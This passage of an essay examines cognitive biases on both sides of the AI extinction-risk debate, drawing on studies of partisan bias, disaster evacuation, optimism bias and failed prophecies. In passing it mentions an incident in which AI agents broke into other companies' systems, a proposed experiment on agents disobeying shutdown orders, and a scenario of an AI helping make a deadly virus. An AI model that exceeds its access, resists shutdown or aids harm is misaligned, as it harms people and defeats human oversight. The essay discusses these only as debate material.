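Even if believers and skeptics both engage in motivated reasoning, one camp could be much more biased than the other. In American politics, the researcher Dan Kahan has found that liberals and conservatives both readily accept information that fits their values and look for ways to reject information that doesn't. The philosopher Robin McKenna points out in *Asymmetrical Irrationality* that conservatives might still do this more than liberals, or that it might affect their thinking more.

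Bias may also be more common in one camp, even if it is equally strong in both. Biased believers and biased skeptics might exaggerate by the same amount, but if half of one camp is biased and only a tenth of the other, a listener has more reason to be wary of a speaker from the first camp.

Biases that are equally large and equally common can still change conclusions by different amounts. Suppose a bias doubles the odds a person gives to a catastrophe, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An estimate of 1 percent rises to about 2 percent, while an estimate of 50 percent rises to about 67 percent.

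The effect of a bias also depends on the people around the person who has it. McKenna discusses the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that liberals and conservatives both defer to people who share their politics. On climate change, liberals are luckier because the people they defer to know more about it. Similarly, two engineers in different offices could each adopt their colleagues' prevailing opinion about AI risk. They would be equally biased, but one could be right only because her colleagues were.

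### The pressures on each camp

Each camp tends to mention only the pressures that would explain the other's mistakes. The table puts both sets together.

| Pressure | Could raise an estimate of the danger | Could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants from donors who fear extinction | Shares in an AI company that regulation might hurt |
| Career | A safety job that would be pointless if the risk were negligible | A life's work on making AI more capable |
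| Group loyalty | Friends who treat the danger as obvious | Colleagues who treat it as science fiction |
| Emotional comfort | Anger at AI that needs a justification | Relief at having nothing to fear, or hope that AI will cure diseases |
| Public reputation | Past warnings | Past dismissals of warnings |

Believers can feel the pressures in the right-hand column too. Many of them like technology and expect a safe superintelligence to cure diseases and perhaps save their own families from early deaths. They would love to be convinced that AI is safe, so they may overrate a bad argument that it is. An employee of an AI company who fears extinction may also own shares that would lose value if governments acted on her fear.

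Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, but readers can check this argument without trusting him.

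The financial explanation is harder to apply to company leaders who warn about their own products. A warning might impress investors, or it might lead to regulation that costs the company money. Unless an accuser can show which effect is larger, nobody can say which opinion an executive motivated only by money would hold.

The most detailed evidence about career and comfort is Yoshua Bengio's account of himself in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio, one of the three "godfathers" of AI, began his research career in 1986. He recalls reading a draft of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Over the following months, he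 changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He writes that it is painful to think one's work might be destructive, and that people therefore look for reassuring arguments. He has a small grandchild, and on some days he wishes he could brush the thought of catastrophe away.

People who change their minds are often hard on their old opinions. Bengio also had an ordinary reason to be calm in 2019, since AI was much less capable then, and he became worried after better systems appeared. His account is good evidence that an eminent researcher can feel pressure toward skepticism, but it doesn't show how much the pressure changed his estimate. He now has a reputation for warning about AI, which could bias him the other way, and he says biases most likely still affect his thinking.

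Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a Boston University group whose own views of AI range from cautious optimism to extreme worry, describe pressures on the technology's critics. AI threatens the income and status of writers, artists and academics, which they think tempts them to accept weak arguments against it. In some of these circles, opposing AI signals moral seriousness, and anyone who disagrees risks a pile-on. Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber.

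Resentment of AI could push a person toward either camp. A professor who hopes that AI is useless will like the argument that it only imitates thought, which makes extinction seem less likely. If he mainly wants governments to stop AI, he may prefer the argument that it could kill everyone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that company leaders have come to believe their own hype, so they see motivated reasoning among both AI's promoters and its opponents. However, they give examples rather than measurements.

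Reputation has a similar effect in both camps. Pinker has failed predictions about AI to defend, and Alexander has put his name to a scenario that gives dates. Bengio observes that it is hard to admit a mistake to oneself or in front of others.

### Motivation gaps

Even if the two camps were equally biased, one might publish much better arguments. Effective altruists and their critics have debated whether a "motivation gap" could explain this. People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to write about it, raise money, recruit others and prepare answers to objections, while those who think the risk is negligible have little reason to do anything about it. Similarly, few atheists go door to door to argue that there is no God.

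The skeptics who do take the trouble are therefore likely to have another motive, such as dislike of believers, political rivalry or the fun of mocking strange ideas. These motives tend to produce hostile or careless criticism. A newcomer who compares the two sides will find believers more polite and better prepared, and may conclude that they are right, though she would probably have found the same thing if they were wrong.

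One side could have better arguments just because more people work on it. Suppose each careful writer has a 10 percent chance of finding a very persuasive argument, whichever side they take. A side with 50 writers then has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one, while a side with five has only about a 41 percent chance.

The difference in motivation between believers and skeptics is a selection effect, and it gives no reason to think the less motivated skeptics are right. The people who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer cared more about the subject than those who were unconcerned, and they were correct. But if few able skeptics have looked for good arguments, the poor quality of the skeptics' arguments is weaker evidence that they are wrong.

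Swoboda and colleagues noticed a pattern that fits this explanation. In the media they found plenty of criticism of the focus on extinction, but hardly any scholarly work that developed it systematically. A believer can reply that such work is scarce because there are few good arguments to find. The shortage may also have eased since then. Narayanan and Kapoor published their long essay in April 2025, and Pinker has since argued his case at length.

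One reply to the motivation gap is that effort doesn't make a hostile critic careful. Someone who writes sneering posts for free might just write longer ones if paid. Much of the early work on AI risk came from people who gained neither money nor status from it, so something else must have made them careful. Defenders of the argument can accept this and say that motivation is necessary for careful work but not sufficient.

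Another reply is that skeptics have plenty of motivation, because people enjoy criticizing anyone who seems to claim the moral high ground. This explains why criticism is common, but not why anyone would spend months making it rigorous. A bigger problem for the argument is that the gap in motivation can close or reverse once regulation threatens AI companies' profits, because the companies then have a reason to pay for skeptical research and publicity. Johnston reports that industry insiders promoted attacks on people who warn about AI, which suggests that some of this effort has begun, although the attacks were insulting posts rather than research.

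### What psychologists found in American politics

Incentives show which way a bias might push but not how large it is. Psychologists have come closer to measuring the size of bias among American liberals and conservatives, who also accuse each other of it. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. In a typical experiment, participants judged information that was identical except for which side it favored. In one from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about invented studies of whether it deters murder. Both groups rated the same methods as better when the results agreed with their views.

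Ditto and colleagues expressed the bias as a correlation, where 0 means people judged both versions alike and higher numbers mean they favored their own side more. The average across all the experiments was 0.245, a small to medium effect.

| | Average bias | Margin of error for the average (95%) | Likely range of true effects across studies (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 | −0.038 to 0.508 |
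| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 | −0.059 to 0.569 |
| Conservatives minus liberals | 0.009 | −0.020 to 0.038 | −0.175 to 0.175 |

They calculated the difference within each study before averaging, so the last row isn't exactly the gap between the other two. The two sides were about equally biased on average, but often not in single experiments. In one about health care, conservatives had a bias of 0.449 and liberals 0.106. In another, about several social policies, liberals had a bias of 0.536 and conservatives −0.201, so the conservatives leaned slightly toward the liberal version. The averages also don't show whether most people on a side were slightly biased or a few were very biased.

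Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between the two groups. They denied that the bias was irrational, because it can make sense to judge new information by what one already believes. They also called it incoherent to discuss bias without standards of accuracy and consistency. In their view, other research suggests that good habits of thought are more common among American liberals.

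Ditto (2019) answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that most of the original researchers were not comparing liberals with conservatives, so they had little reason to favor either outcome. He addressed rationality by distinguishing between believing a study's conclusion and judging its quality. A supporter of the death penalty may reasonably keep supporting it after reading one study against it. But if she judges every study's quality by whether it agrees with her, no evidence can change her mind.

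That distinction is less sharp than Ditto's argument requires. As in the earlier newsletter example, people can reason correctly and still judge the same source differently. A surprising result can indicate a flaw that the description of a study leaves out. Ditto's stronger examples concern conduct that participants could judge directly. In one experiment, people watching the same video of a protest were more likely to see intimidation when they opposed the protesters' cause, with a bias of 0.366. He also cites an experiment in which people judged whether marks on ballots were valid votes, but his team's table lists a bias of only 0.041 among 100 participants, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

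The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment by Tyler Hubeny and colleagues. The researchers gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true. They accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than those that flattered the other. Because the teams were random, differences in what people already knew or believed can't explain the result. The experiment supports Ditto's view that loyalty can distort judgment, but it doesn't show that loyalty distorts liberal and conservative judgment equally.

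Part of the disagreement is about which standard a biased person violates. Baron and Jost want to include accuracy, as Kelly does. Ditto is interested in how people process information, and points out that two groups could treat evidence the same way and still reach different beliefs because they had seen different evidence. If one group's beliefs were more accurate, that wouldn't show that its members had reasoned better. Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions, and someone who says that believers and skeptics are "equally biased" needs to say which standard they mean.

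### What carries over to the dispute about AI

The political research gives both camps reason to expect that they judge evidence in their own favor. If belonging to an arbitrary team can affect what people accept about Nobel Prizes, years among friends who fear AI, or who laugh at that fear, could plausibly affect how they interpret a safety test. Participants in the studies were about as biased in judging scientific information as other kinds, so a technical subject doesn't protect against bias.

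The equal averages for liberals and conservatives are much less likely to carry over to believers and skeptics. Liberals and conservatives disagree about many subjects, and the meta-analysis averaged over abortion, taxes, gun control and more, so a side that was more biased on one topic could be less biased on another. Believers and skeptics disagree mainly about one topic, so their biases can't balance out in this way. The wide range in the table is therefore a better guide than the average, and it means either side could be noticeably more biased.

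The political studies also didn't address some characteristics of the two camps. Some believers and skeptics build AI for a living, and many have thought about the subject for years. Researchers could test them directly by asking members of both camps to rate the quality of an experiment on AI agents. The descriptions they read would be identical except for whether the agents obeyed an order to shut down. Even if the camps proved equally biased, the result would apply only to how people judge evidence they are shown, and the camps might still differ in which evidence they look for.

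### Why equal bias does not put the truth in the middle

Even if believers and skeptics are equally biased, the real chance of catastrophe need not lie halfway between their estimates. Suppose skeptics put the chance at 1 percent and believers at 25 percent, and both have exaggerated by a factor of three in odds, the skeptics downward and the believers upward. Correcting for this gives about 3 percent and 10 percent, both below the halfway point of 13 percent.

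The skeptics' estimate of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by three gives 3 to 99, or about 3 percent. The believers' 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and dividing by three gives 1 to 9, or 10 percent. The camps still disagree after a full correction for bias, and both corrected estimates are below 13 percent, the midpoint of the original estimates.

The remaining gap must have some other cause, such as different information or different premises about how AI works. Equal and opposite biases would explain the whole disagreement only if each camp had exaggerated by a factor of about 5.7, which would put both corrected estimates at about 5.5 percent. Anyone who says that bias explains why the camps disagree would therefore need evidence that the biases are about that large.

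Both camps might also be biased in the same direction, if people in general lean toward alarm or toward complacency. If both had understated the odds by a factor of three, the corrected estimates would be about 3 percent and 50 percent. The camps would be equally biased, and correcting the bias would widen the gap between them in percentage points.

Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. If the believers raised their estimate from 25 to 75 percent without new evidence, the midpoint would move from 13 to 38 percent.

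## Whether people exaggerate or underrate the chance of catastrophe

Skeptics of AI risk tend to say that people dwell on bad news and frightening stories, while believers tend to say that people expect normal life to continue. Psychologists and disaster researchers have found evidence for both tendencies, though some of it is weaker than commonly thought. Whether people exaggerate or underrate a danger depends on the kind of event.

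### Staying put after a warning

The case for normalcy bias relies heavily on examples of people ignoring warnings. After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, officials taught residents to prepare for the next one. *Can nudges save lives?* reports that the share of residents who had checked on shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2 percent in 2015 to 57.2 percent in 2018. Yet only 0.74 percent evacuated when heavy rain struck that year. In 2015, a flood in the Japanese city of Joso stranded more than 4,000 people. According to *Facilitating Community Risk Communication for Wide-Area Evacuation during Large-Scale Floods*, most of those affected had stayed because they did not expect the rain to flood them or because it was hard to move elderly people. Another 12 percent of responses mentioned neighbors who weren't leaving.

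In other disasters, most people evacuate. *Survival-oriented personality factors are associated with various types of social support* reports that 68 percent of 1,412 surveyed survivors of Japan's 2011 tsunami said they had evacuated, although a survey of survivors leaves out the people who stayed and died. During another tsunami warning in 2022, about 960 of the 1,400 people in Yamato Village evacuated. *Preliminary Observations and Impact in Japan of the Tsunami* describes interviews on the island suggesting that memories of 2011 were a major reason.

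These rates don't measure bias, because staying home is the right choice for someone whose house is on safe ground. People in real danger may also stay for reasons other than disbelief. In one coastal city, the 2011 tsunami arrived about an hour after the earthquake. *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* found that older residents with stronger social relationships were more likely to die that day, possibly because they tried to help others.

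Popular accounts of normalcy bias often cite the World Trade Center, where 70 percent of survivors from the north tower talked to others before leaving. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, 2005) presented the figures from a US government investigation that interviewed 803 survivors by telephone. In the north tower, 46 percent gathered belongings first, but only 3 percent continued working. By the time the second plane hit the south tower, 16 minutes after the first impact, 92 percent of the north tower's survivors had started to leave. In the south tower, 91 percent had also started to leave, despite an announcement that their building was secure.

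Interviews with survivors could miss the slowest people. That matters little for the north tower, where 1,355 of the 1,462 occupants who died were at or above the floors the plane hit. It may matter more for the south tower, where 619 of the 630 dead were at or above the impact floors and had had 16 minutes to get below them before the plane hit.

Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, found that people who waited longer to evacuate tended to have seen more signs of damage, judged the event more serious and looked for more information. If people had delayed because they thought nothing was wrong, those who saw the least danger should have been slowest. The delay may partly explain the result, since people who took longer had more time to see damage. But the result fits people trying to work out what to do better than it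 fits people in denial.

The disaster psychologist Katsuya Yamori goes further in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (2009), arguing that normalcy bias is not strong when people face an alert and mostly takes shape afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. The argument is theoretical, but Yamori identifies a real difficulty. Someone who explains an evacuation after a flood already knows that the water came, which the residents didn't know at the time.

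### Near misses

The evidence for complacency is better where people have escaped a disaster by luck. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, told some participants about earlier storms that could have caused damage but happened not to. These participants were less likely to buy flood insurance, and the effect also appeared among people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second experiment, about whether to evacuate, the effect remained strong when the stated probability of damage was varied.

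A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

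These were hypothetical decisions. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) examines a real near miss, using a telephone survey of 871 Florida residents conducted over five days in 2019 as the storm approached. Dorian never made landfall in Florida, and the 255 residents who answered a second survey several months later were less worried about flooding than before. That may be complacency, or just relief that the hurricane had passed.

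False alarms have a less consistent effect. Researchers found that an unnecessary evacuation for Hurricane Bertha played only a minor role in how South Carolinians responded to Hurricane Fran, according to Crisis Response Journal. They had expected it to make people ignore the second storm. But in *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, residents said that earlier false warnings were one reason they had not believed there would be a destructive flood.

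The Hugging Face incident can be read in both of the ways Tinsley and colleagues describe. Futrelle treated it as a sign of worse to come, while Ball stressed that the operators could have switched the agents off. In the hurricane experiments, the researchers stipulated that luck prevented the damage, so people who felt reassured were mistaken. Nobody has settled how much luck was involved when AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Anyone who accuses others of near-miss complacency therefore first needs evidence that the incident could easily have been much worse.

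### Optimism about oneself

People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe sometimes attribute others' lack of worry to optimism bias, the supposed tendency to expect better outcomes than the facts justify. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. Many later studies found the same.

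*Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) showed that unbiased people can look too optimistic as a group. Suppose 5 in 100 people will catch a disease, and everyone knows whether they will be among them. A questionnaire asks them to rate their chance of catching it from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 95 who will stay healthy answer −3, and the five who will fall ill answer +3. The average is −2.7, which looks like strong optimism even though every answer is correct.

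Real people know much less about their futures, but partial knowledge produces a weaker version of the same pattern. Because the artifact depends on how rare the event is, it can be tested for by asking about rare good events. Most people are right to think their own chance of such an event is below average, so an unbiased group should look pessimistic. Many of the classic studies asked mainly about rare misfortunes, for which the artifact and genuine optimism would produce the same answers.

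A second line of research is the subject of a similar dispute. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who learned the average risk of a misfortune revised their estimate of their own risk more when the news was good than when it was bad. In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues showed that simulated people who updated without bias could show the same difference. Sharot's group has defended the finding with revised analyses.

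Even if people are too optimistic about their own lives, that is weak evidence that they underrate the risk of extinction. A smoker can hope to fare better than other smokers, but nobody can expect to fare better than average in an event that kills everyone. A believer who uses this research against skeptics would have to show that people are also too optimistic about humanity as a whole.

### Evidence for alarm

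People often seem gloomier about society than about their own surroundings. In October 2023, 77 percent of Americans told Gallup that crime had risen nationally over the past year, but only 55 percent said it had risen in their own area. The FBI later reported that violent crime had fallen by about 3 percent that year. One explanation is that people know their own area from experience but learn about the rest of the country from the news, which covers bad events more than good ones.

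Audiences may favor negative news. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, showed news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries while measuring their heart rates and the sweat on their skin. Negative stories produced stronger reactions on average, though individuals varied a great deal. These findings are evidence about attention and only indirectly about whether people exaggerate risk, because a person can react strongly to a story without thinking the event is likely.

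Lichtenstein and colleagues' *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) comes closer to measuring exaggeration, because it compared people's estimates with death statistics. Participants overestimated rare causes of death, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as diabetes and stroke. Random error would produce some of this pattern, since uncertain guesses tend toward the middle. But participants also tended to give higher figures for dramatic causes than for less dramatic ones that killed similar numbers.

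Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) found that the public's ratings of a hazard depend heavily on dread, which combines a feeling of having no control with the potential for mass death. Novelty and invisibility form a separate dimension. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. Extinction by AI would score high on dread, and AI is also new. However, a person who calls a dreaded hazard "riskier" may just consider a thousand deaths in one disaster worse than a thousand in separate accidents, without thinking the disaster more probable.

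### Which kind of event AI catastrophe resembles

Whether people exaggerate or underrate the chance of a rare event can depend on how they learn about it. Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4 points. Of the people who read the probabilities, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 88 percent of those who had to learn the odds by sampling the options.

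Small samples explain much of the difference. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has about a 21 percent chance of never seeing it fail. With rarer events, experience misleads more people. If a valley has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, about 60 percent of people who live there for 50 years will never see a flood. They may feel safe without having reasoned badly, because their experience gives them too little information.

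People have only lived through years without human extinction, which could make the danger seem too small, but they also read and hear descriptions of it, which could make it seem too large. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang point out that judging the risk by memorable examples could lower people's estimates as well as raise them, since nobody can remember an extinction. They also suggest that repetition could make both headlines about doom and company claims about safety more believable. They base these predictions on research on other subjects and propose experiments to test them.

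In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would refuse it, yet they react mildly to similar figures for AI. He suggests this is because nuclear power calls up images of bombs and meltdowns, while AI seems like a helpful everyday tool. An experiment reported by the University of Zurich found that headlines about existential threats made people more afraid of them, but people remained much more worried about present problems such as job losses. The experiment did not test which worry was more accurate.

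The table compares AI catastrophe with the kinds of event that researchers have studied.

| Kind of event | Usual direction of error | Does AI catastrophe fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal misfortune | Underestimated, but the evidence is disputed | Poorly, since it would happen to everyone |
| Trouble in society at large | Overestimated | Yes |
| Rare event known from uneventful experience | Underestimated | Yes |
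| Rare event known from vivid description | Overestimated | Yes, for people who read or watch such scenarios |
| Near miss | Either, depending on how people interpret it | Only if recent incidents were close to disaster |

Some biases can lead people to exaggerate the chance of an AI catastrophe and others can lead them to underrate it, so the existence of a bias doesn't show whether a particular estimate is too high. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* also urges caution in applying this research, because many experiments on cognitive biases have failed to replicate.

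### The record of failed prophecies

Another argument for skepticism, based on history rather than psychology, is that people have predicted disaster many times and civilization is still here. A commenter on *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 post by the researcher Stefan Schubert, quotes a list of predicted disasters by the cartoonist Scott Adams. The list includes population outgrowing the food supply, as Thomas Malthus predicted, as well as nuclear war, oil running out and the American economy collapsing under debt.

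Other commenters object that Malthus was describing what would happen if population grew without limit, and that the Soviet Union's peaceful end surprised people who had expected to need a way out of nuclear war. A list of famous failed warnings also leaves out the ones that came true. Measuring how often warnings fail would require a representative sample, including the dull and forgotten ones.

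People can show good judgment even if almost all their warnings turn out to be false. Suppose that a missed disaster does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that an alarm always prevents the disaster. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected harm is 100*p* from silence and 1 − *p* from an alarm. The two are equal when *p* is 1/101, or just under 1 percent. Sounding the alarm is therefore right at a probability of about 1 percent, and about 99 of every 100 alarms sounded at that level will be false even if nobody is biased.

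The threshold for raising an alarm depends on how much worse a missed disaster would be than a false alarm. If it were only ten times as bad, the threshold would rise to 1/11, or about 9 percent. Believers will say that extinction is far more than 100 times worse than a needless precaution. Skeptics can answer that halting AI might itself cause deaths by delaying medical treatments, that an alarm may not prevent anything, and that repeated false alarms could make people stop listening.

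This calculation justifies giving warnings, but not overstating probabilities. Suppose a forecaster warns of 20 independent disasters and none of them happens. If she gave each a 1 percent chance and her estimates were accurate, this would happen about 82 percent of the time. If she gave each a 20 percent chance, it would happen only about 1 percent of the time, and her listeners would have good reason to discount her next estimate. Her own record is the relevant one, however, because Malthus's mistakes are weak evidence about a computer scientist's judgment.

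People may also confuse how likely a catastrophe is with whether the risk deserves action. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, found that participants thought an event more probable when its consequences were severe, even when the information about its frequency was the same. Someone who rightly concludes that a 1 percent risk of extinction deserves action might come to believe that the risk is higher. This bias toward alarm would be easy to miss because the decision to act would still be correct.

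Predictions of extinction raise a further problem, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Anyone who consults the historical record will find that all such predictions have failed, whether the danger was tiny or large. Predictions of famine or bankruptcy don't have this problem, because plenty of people would have survived to record that they were right. Our survival may still be some evidence that past dangers were small, although some people conclude that the record is no evidence at all. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen. She could not have observed her own death, but she can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Survival is weaker evidence about a technology that did not exist for most of history.

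Some predictions fail because people act on them. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate scientists whose forecasts lead governments to cut emissions, making the worst forecasts less likely to come true. A forecaster can sometimes allow for this effect. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 30 percent if she announces no risk, and falls by half a percentage point for every point she announces. If she announces 30 percent, the real chance falls to 15 percent and she looks alarmist, but if she announces 20 percent, the real chance is also 20 percent and her forecast is accurate.

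The claim that a warning prevented a disaster needs evidence, because anyone whose prediction failed could make it. For example, programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, which people expected to cause havoc at the start of 2000, and little went wrong. But the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little about the bug also had few problems. That suggests the warnings were at least partly exaggerated, even if some repairs were essential.

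### Sleepwalk bias and real sleepwalking

Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to assume that people will not react to a disaster they can see coming. One of his examples is Marx, who predicted that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution. Schubert thinks the bias arises partly because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it, and partly because people mix up predictions of what will happen with warnings about what would happen if nobody acted. In a later comment, he wrote that the debate about AI risk contains an element of this bias.

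Schubert was criticizing a story by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which an AI helps someone create a virus that kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, quotes Schubert's objection that people understand oil spills, while a deadly accident with a new and rapidly improving technology would frighten them much more. Barnett argues that many believers in AI risk had assumed an "inattentive humanity", and that the events of 2023, including a British summit on AI safety and an executive order by President Biden, had proved them wrong. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows that attention can also fade or change direction.

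The mistake could be large. Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if governments do little and 5 percent if they respond strongly. The first thinks a strong response has a 20 percent chance, and so estimates the overall risk at 25 percent. The second thinks it has an 80 percent chance, and so estimates the risk at 10 percent. They agree about the technology, and they could discover this by stating the two conditional estimates separately.

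People do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. Schubert's commenters mention the 2008 financial crisis, the crisis before the First World War, which diplomats had more than a month to resolve, and the *Titanic*, which took over two and a half hours to sink while lifeboats left partly empty. Schubert replies that he never denied such cases and claims only that people expect them too often. Nobody has the representative sample needed to show that he is right.

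He does list conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely. A disaster may arrive too quickly, be hard to observe or seem less urgent than other problems. Rivalry or the temptation to leave the work to others may prevent cooperation. The problem may also be technically harder than people expected. Coxon describes such rivalry among companies that race because they expect their rivals to race. Eliezer Yudkowsky's older scenario, in which a small team's AI improves itself within weeks or hours, would leave no time to react. Barnett thinks that scenario now looks very unlikely, but he accepts that governments might respond energetically and still choose poor rules. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035, so his optimism can also be checked against events.

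### What either camp can fairly say

Skeptics can fairly say that a vivid scenario may feel more probable than it is. They can also ask forecasters who assume a passive public to explain why nobody reacts, and point to a forecaster's own run of confident predictions that failed. But the argument that "people have always predicted doom" does not justify putting the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero.

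Believers in AI risk can fairly say that humanity's survival so far is limited reassurance, and that a false alarm may have been worth raising. If an AI incident nearly became a disaster, they can also cite the near-miss experiments as a reason to distrust relief. Much of the research on "normalcy bias" concerns ordinary people deciding whether to leave a building or a flood zone, so the term doesn't explain why a particular skeptic who has studied AI risk remains calm.

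Neither camp can use this research to calculate how far off the other's estimate is. Lichtenstein and colleagues could measure exaggeration because they could compare people's guesses with death statistics, but no such statistics exist for human extinction.

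## Whether daily work with AI models leads people to underestimate progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can often be checked within a few years, while nobody can score a forecast of extinction. Capability forecasts matter to the dispute over AI risk because people who expect slow progress have less reason to fear AI soon. Some of those people work with AI every day, and that work may lead them to underestimate progress.

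### Three hypotheses about insiders

An engineer who debugs AI models spends her day on their failures. She might think the models are worse than they are and assume that later models will have the same problems. The proximity hypothesis is that, among people who are otherwise alike, those who spend more time on models' failures forecast slower progress, and that progress turns out to be faster than they forecast.

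An engineer who works with AI models every day and mostly sees their failures could allow for that when judging progress, just as a mechanic who mostly sees broken cars doesn't conclude that most cars are broken. She also sees how many old faults disappear when a new version arrives, which might make her expect faster progress than other people do.

Underestimating how good AI is now makes every forecast late by the same amount, while underestimating how fast it improves delays distant forecasts more than near ones. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every six months. It will reach 16 times today's length after four doublings, or two years. A forecaster who thinks AI can handle tasks only half as long as it really can will expect five doublings and answer two and a half years, and will be six months late on any other target too. A forecaster who judges today's AI correctly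 but thinks the length doubles only once a year will answer four years.

A rival explanation is that insiders are better informed because they use new models before the public does. This advantage should be greatest for near-term forecasts, since an engineer who sees a model six months early learns a lot about next year but much less about 2035.

Ball is more skeptical of insiders. His September article appeared under the claim that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more", and that most of their predictions have been wrong. He mentions Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate and co-founder of Google DeepMind, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so leaves drug developers aghast. On this account, constant exposure to hype leads people to expect too much of AI.

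Ball also doubts that insiders have much private information. He points out that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon cited the Hugging Face incident, which anyone could have read about. That is a fair point about the interview, but an insider bound by confidentiality might have to use public examples.

| Hypothesis | Insiders' forecasts compared with other people's | How insiders' forecasts turn out |
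|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Slower, especially among those who handle failures | Too slow |
| Inside information | Faster or slower, with the clearest advantage in the near term | More accurate |
| Immersion in hype | Faster | Too fast |

If AI insiders expect faster progress than the public does, that counts against the idea that daily work with AI models leads people to underestimate progress. But only the actual pace of progress can show whether the insiders were well informed or overexcited.

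### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of guidance systems for nuclear missiles. American planners in the Cold War relied on estimates of how close to a Soviet silo a missile would land. The engineers who produced these estimates knew how many assumptions went into them. Officials who only used the estimates had fewer doubts. Outsiders, including people who preferred bombers to missiles, also had strong doubts. Some critics pointed out that missiles were tested on flights from California to the Marshall Islands but in a war would fly over the North Pole, where differences in gravity might push every warhead off target in the same direction.

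MacKenzie used the term "certainty trough" for the dip in uncertainty among people at a middle distance from the work, who are surer than those closest to it or furthest from it. Applied to AI, it suggests that the engineers who train and test models will be less sure about them than executives and investors are. But being unsure is different from expecting slow progress. An engineer who knows how little anyone understands about a model might forecast a wide range of dates, including some very early ones.

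The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen criticized the idea in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), which drew on interviews and fieldwork with climate modelers. She found that modelers were sometimes less able to see their models' shortcomings than other atmospheric scientists who used the results. She also found it hard to separate producers of knowledge from users, since many groups contribute to a climate model. The same distinction is hard to draw in AI. A researcher who works on pretraining may rarely see a customer's failed request, while a programmer who uses the model all day may know its weaknesses better.

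### How one model can look both strong and weak

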